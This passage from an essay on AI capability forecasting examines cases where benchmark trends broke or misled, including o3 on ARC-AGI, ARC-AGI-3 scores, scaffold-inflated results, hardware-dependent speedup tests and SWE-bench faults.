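An earlier break had a better-known cause, OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning in 2024 to train models that reason at length before they answer. The effect was especially clear on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, so four years of larger models had raised the score by only five percentage points.

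Versions of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored roughly 20–30% in late 2024. In December an early version of its successor, o3, scored 75.7%. If OpenAI did build both on GPT-4o, as SemiAnalysis reported, no one could have predicted the change from pretraining compute. Going from 5% to 75.7% on the logistic curves used earlier would normally take about 10 times the effective compute with a slope of 4, and about 110 times with a slope of 2.

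Part of the gain came from how OpenAI prepared and ran the model. OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles and let it use a great deal of computation. With about 172 times more computation, the score rose to 87.5%. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that used less computation. It scored 53% at its medium setting, which preserved about three-quarters of the original gain, measured in log-odds. A developer who relied on GPT-4o's failure to predict that o3 would fail would have been wrong about either version.

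However, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., May 2025) reported that o3 scored only 3% on a harder version of the test. A new training method can make the old trend useless for predicting performance on one task, while the same model still fails almost completely at a closely related one.

### From under 1% to 79% on ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a third version of its ARC-AGI benchmark, in which the model has to explore an unfamiliar game, work out the goal without instructions and then reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that people could solve every game and that frontier models scored under 1%. In November Anthropic announced an upgrade, with Claude Fable 5.2 as the general-release version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the benchmark's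 standard setup.

Anthropic alone released several generations of models in those eight months, so this case is weak evidence about what a single modest update can do. It is a much better test of the forward form. Anthropic once estimated that effective compute for the best models grew 35-fold a year, and at that rate it would have risen about ninefold over the period. If the score behaves like a success rate, the slope must then have been at least 6, as steep as the steepest curve considered earlier. Someone who assumed a slope of 2 in March would have forecast a November score below 7%.

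The low starting score may have hidden some ability. ARC-AGI-3 scores models partly on how efficiently they play compared with people, so a model that reaches the goal slowly gets little credit. As with the network attack, an evaluator would have needed to look at partial progress to see the rise coming.

### Higher scores without a matching gain in ability

The same model can get very different ARC-AGI-3 scores on different setups. ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Comparing the 100% with an earlier model's standard score would mistake the effect of the adapted software for improvement in the model. The adapted score still matters for safety if users can build similar software.

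Faults in a test can be hard to notice. Anthropic tests how much models can speed up the training of a small language model. For some time it ran this test on whatever processors were available, and the results depended on which one a model got. When Anthropic repeated the tests on fixed hardware in June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6's speedup rose from 22-fold to 36-fold, while Opus 4.6's stayed near 31-fold. This reversed the order of the two models, so an inference from the supposedly stronger model to the weaker one would have started from the wrong ranking.

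On the corrected results, Mythos Preview also looks close to trend on this task, although it broke the trend on a broad index. The speedup grew 2.5-fold from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, then 1.9-fold to Opus 4.6 and 2.0-fold to Mythos Preview, which reached 61. Opus 4.8 reached 33, compared with 51 for Opus 4.7, because it usually stopped after one round of improvements. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, so its average score understated what it could do.

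Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on the software test SWE-bench Verified, which would put it ten months ahead of trend, according to *How good is Mythos?*. But OpenAI had found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the problems, some of which rejected correct solutions. To score 93.9%, the model must have passed more than half of the faulty ones. The essay suggests that the model had memorised some answers. Anthropic checked for this and concluded that memorisation was not the main explanation for the improvement.

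Targeted training is the most difficult case because it can produce a real ability. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on the same model-training competition it had used for Opus 5.5, and found results consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills relevant to AI research. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have optimised the model for similar tasks. The model was still below expert level on two tests that needed more judgment. A model trained on tasks like the competition does get better at that kind of work, but its score may exaggerate its general research ability.

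Giving the predecessor the same practice, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, would show how much of the gain came from the new training. If most of it did, the methods claim has failed even if compute increased only slightly.

### How often trends break

These cases show that trends can break, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often. People wrote about Mythos Preview and o3 because they were surprising. Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the old trend line, so it got much less attention.

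Anthropic's index gives a slightly fairer sample, because the company reports on ordinary models too. Eight models defined the old trend line, and Anthropic has published where six later ones, from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1, fall relative to that line or to the models above it. Any two points fit a line perfectly, so at most twelve of the fourteen models could have broken the trend, and one clearly did. If the twelve were independent, the 95% interval for the rate would be 0.2% to 38%. This sample isn't neutral either, because Anthropic began publishing the index with the model that broke the trend.

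Other breaks may have gone unnoticed. Mythos Preview appeared to be on trend on CyberGym, perhaps only because the test had no room for a higher score. A developer that looks for past breaks in its own records will miss any that happened near the top of a saturated benchmark or in abilities it never tested. Forecasts registered in advance, like those OpenAI proposed in 2023, would give a fairer count of breaks if they covered every release, including those nobody expected to be interesting.
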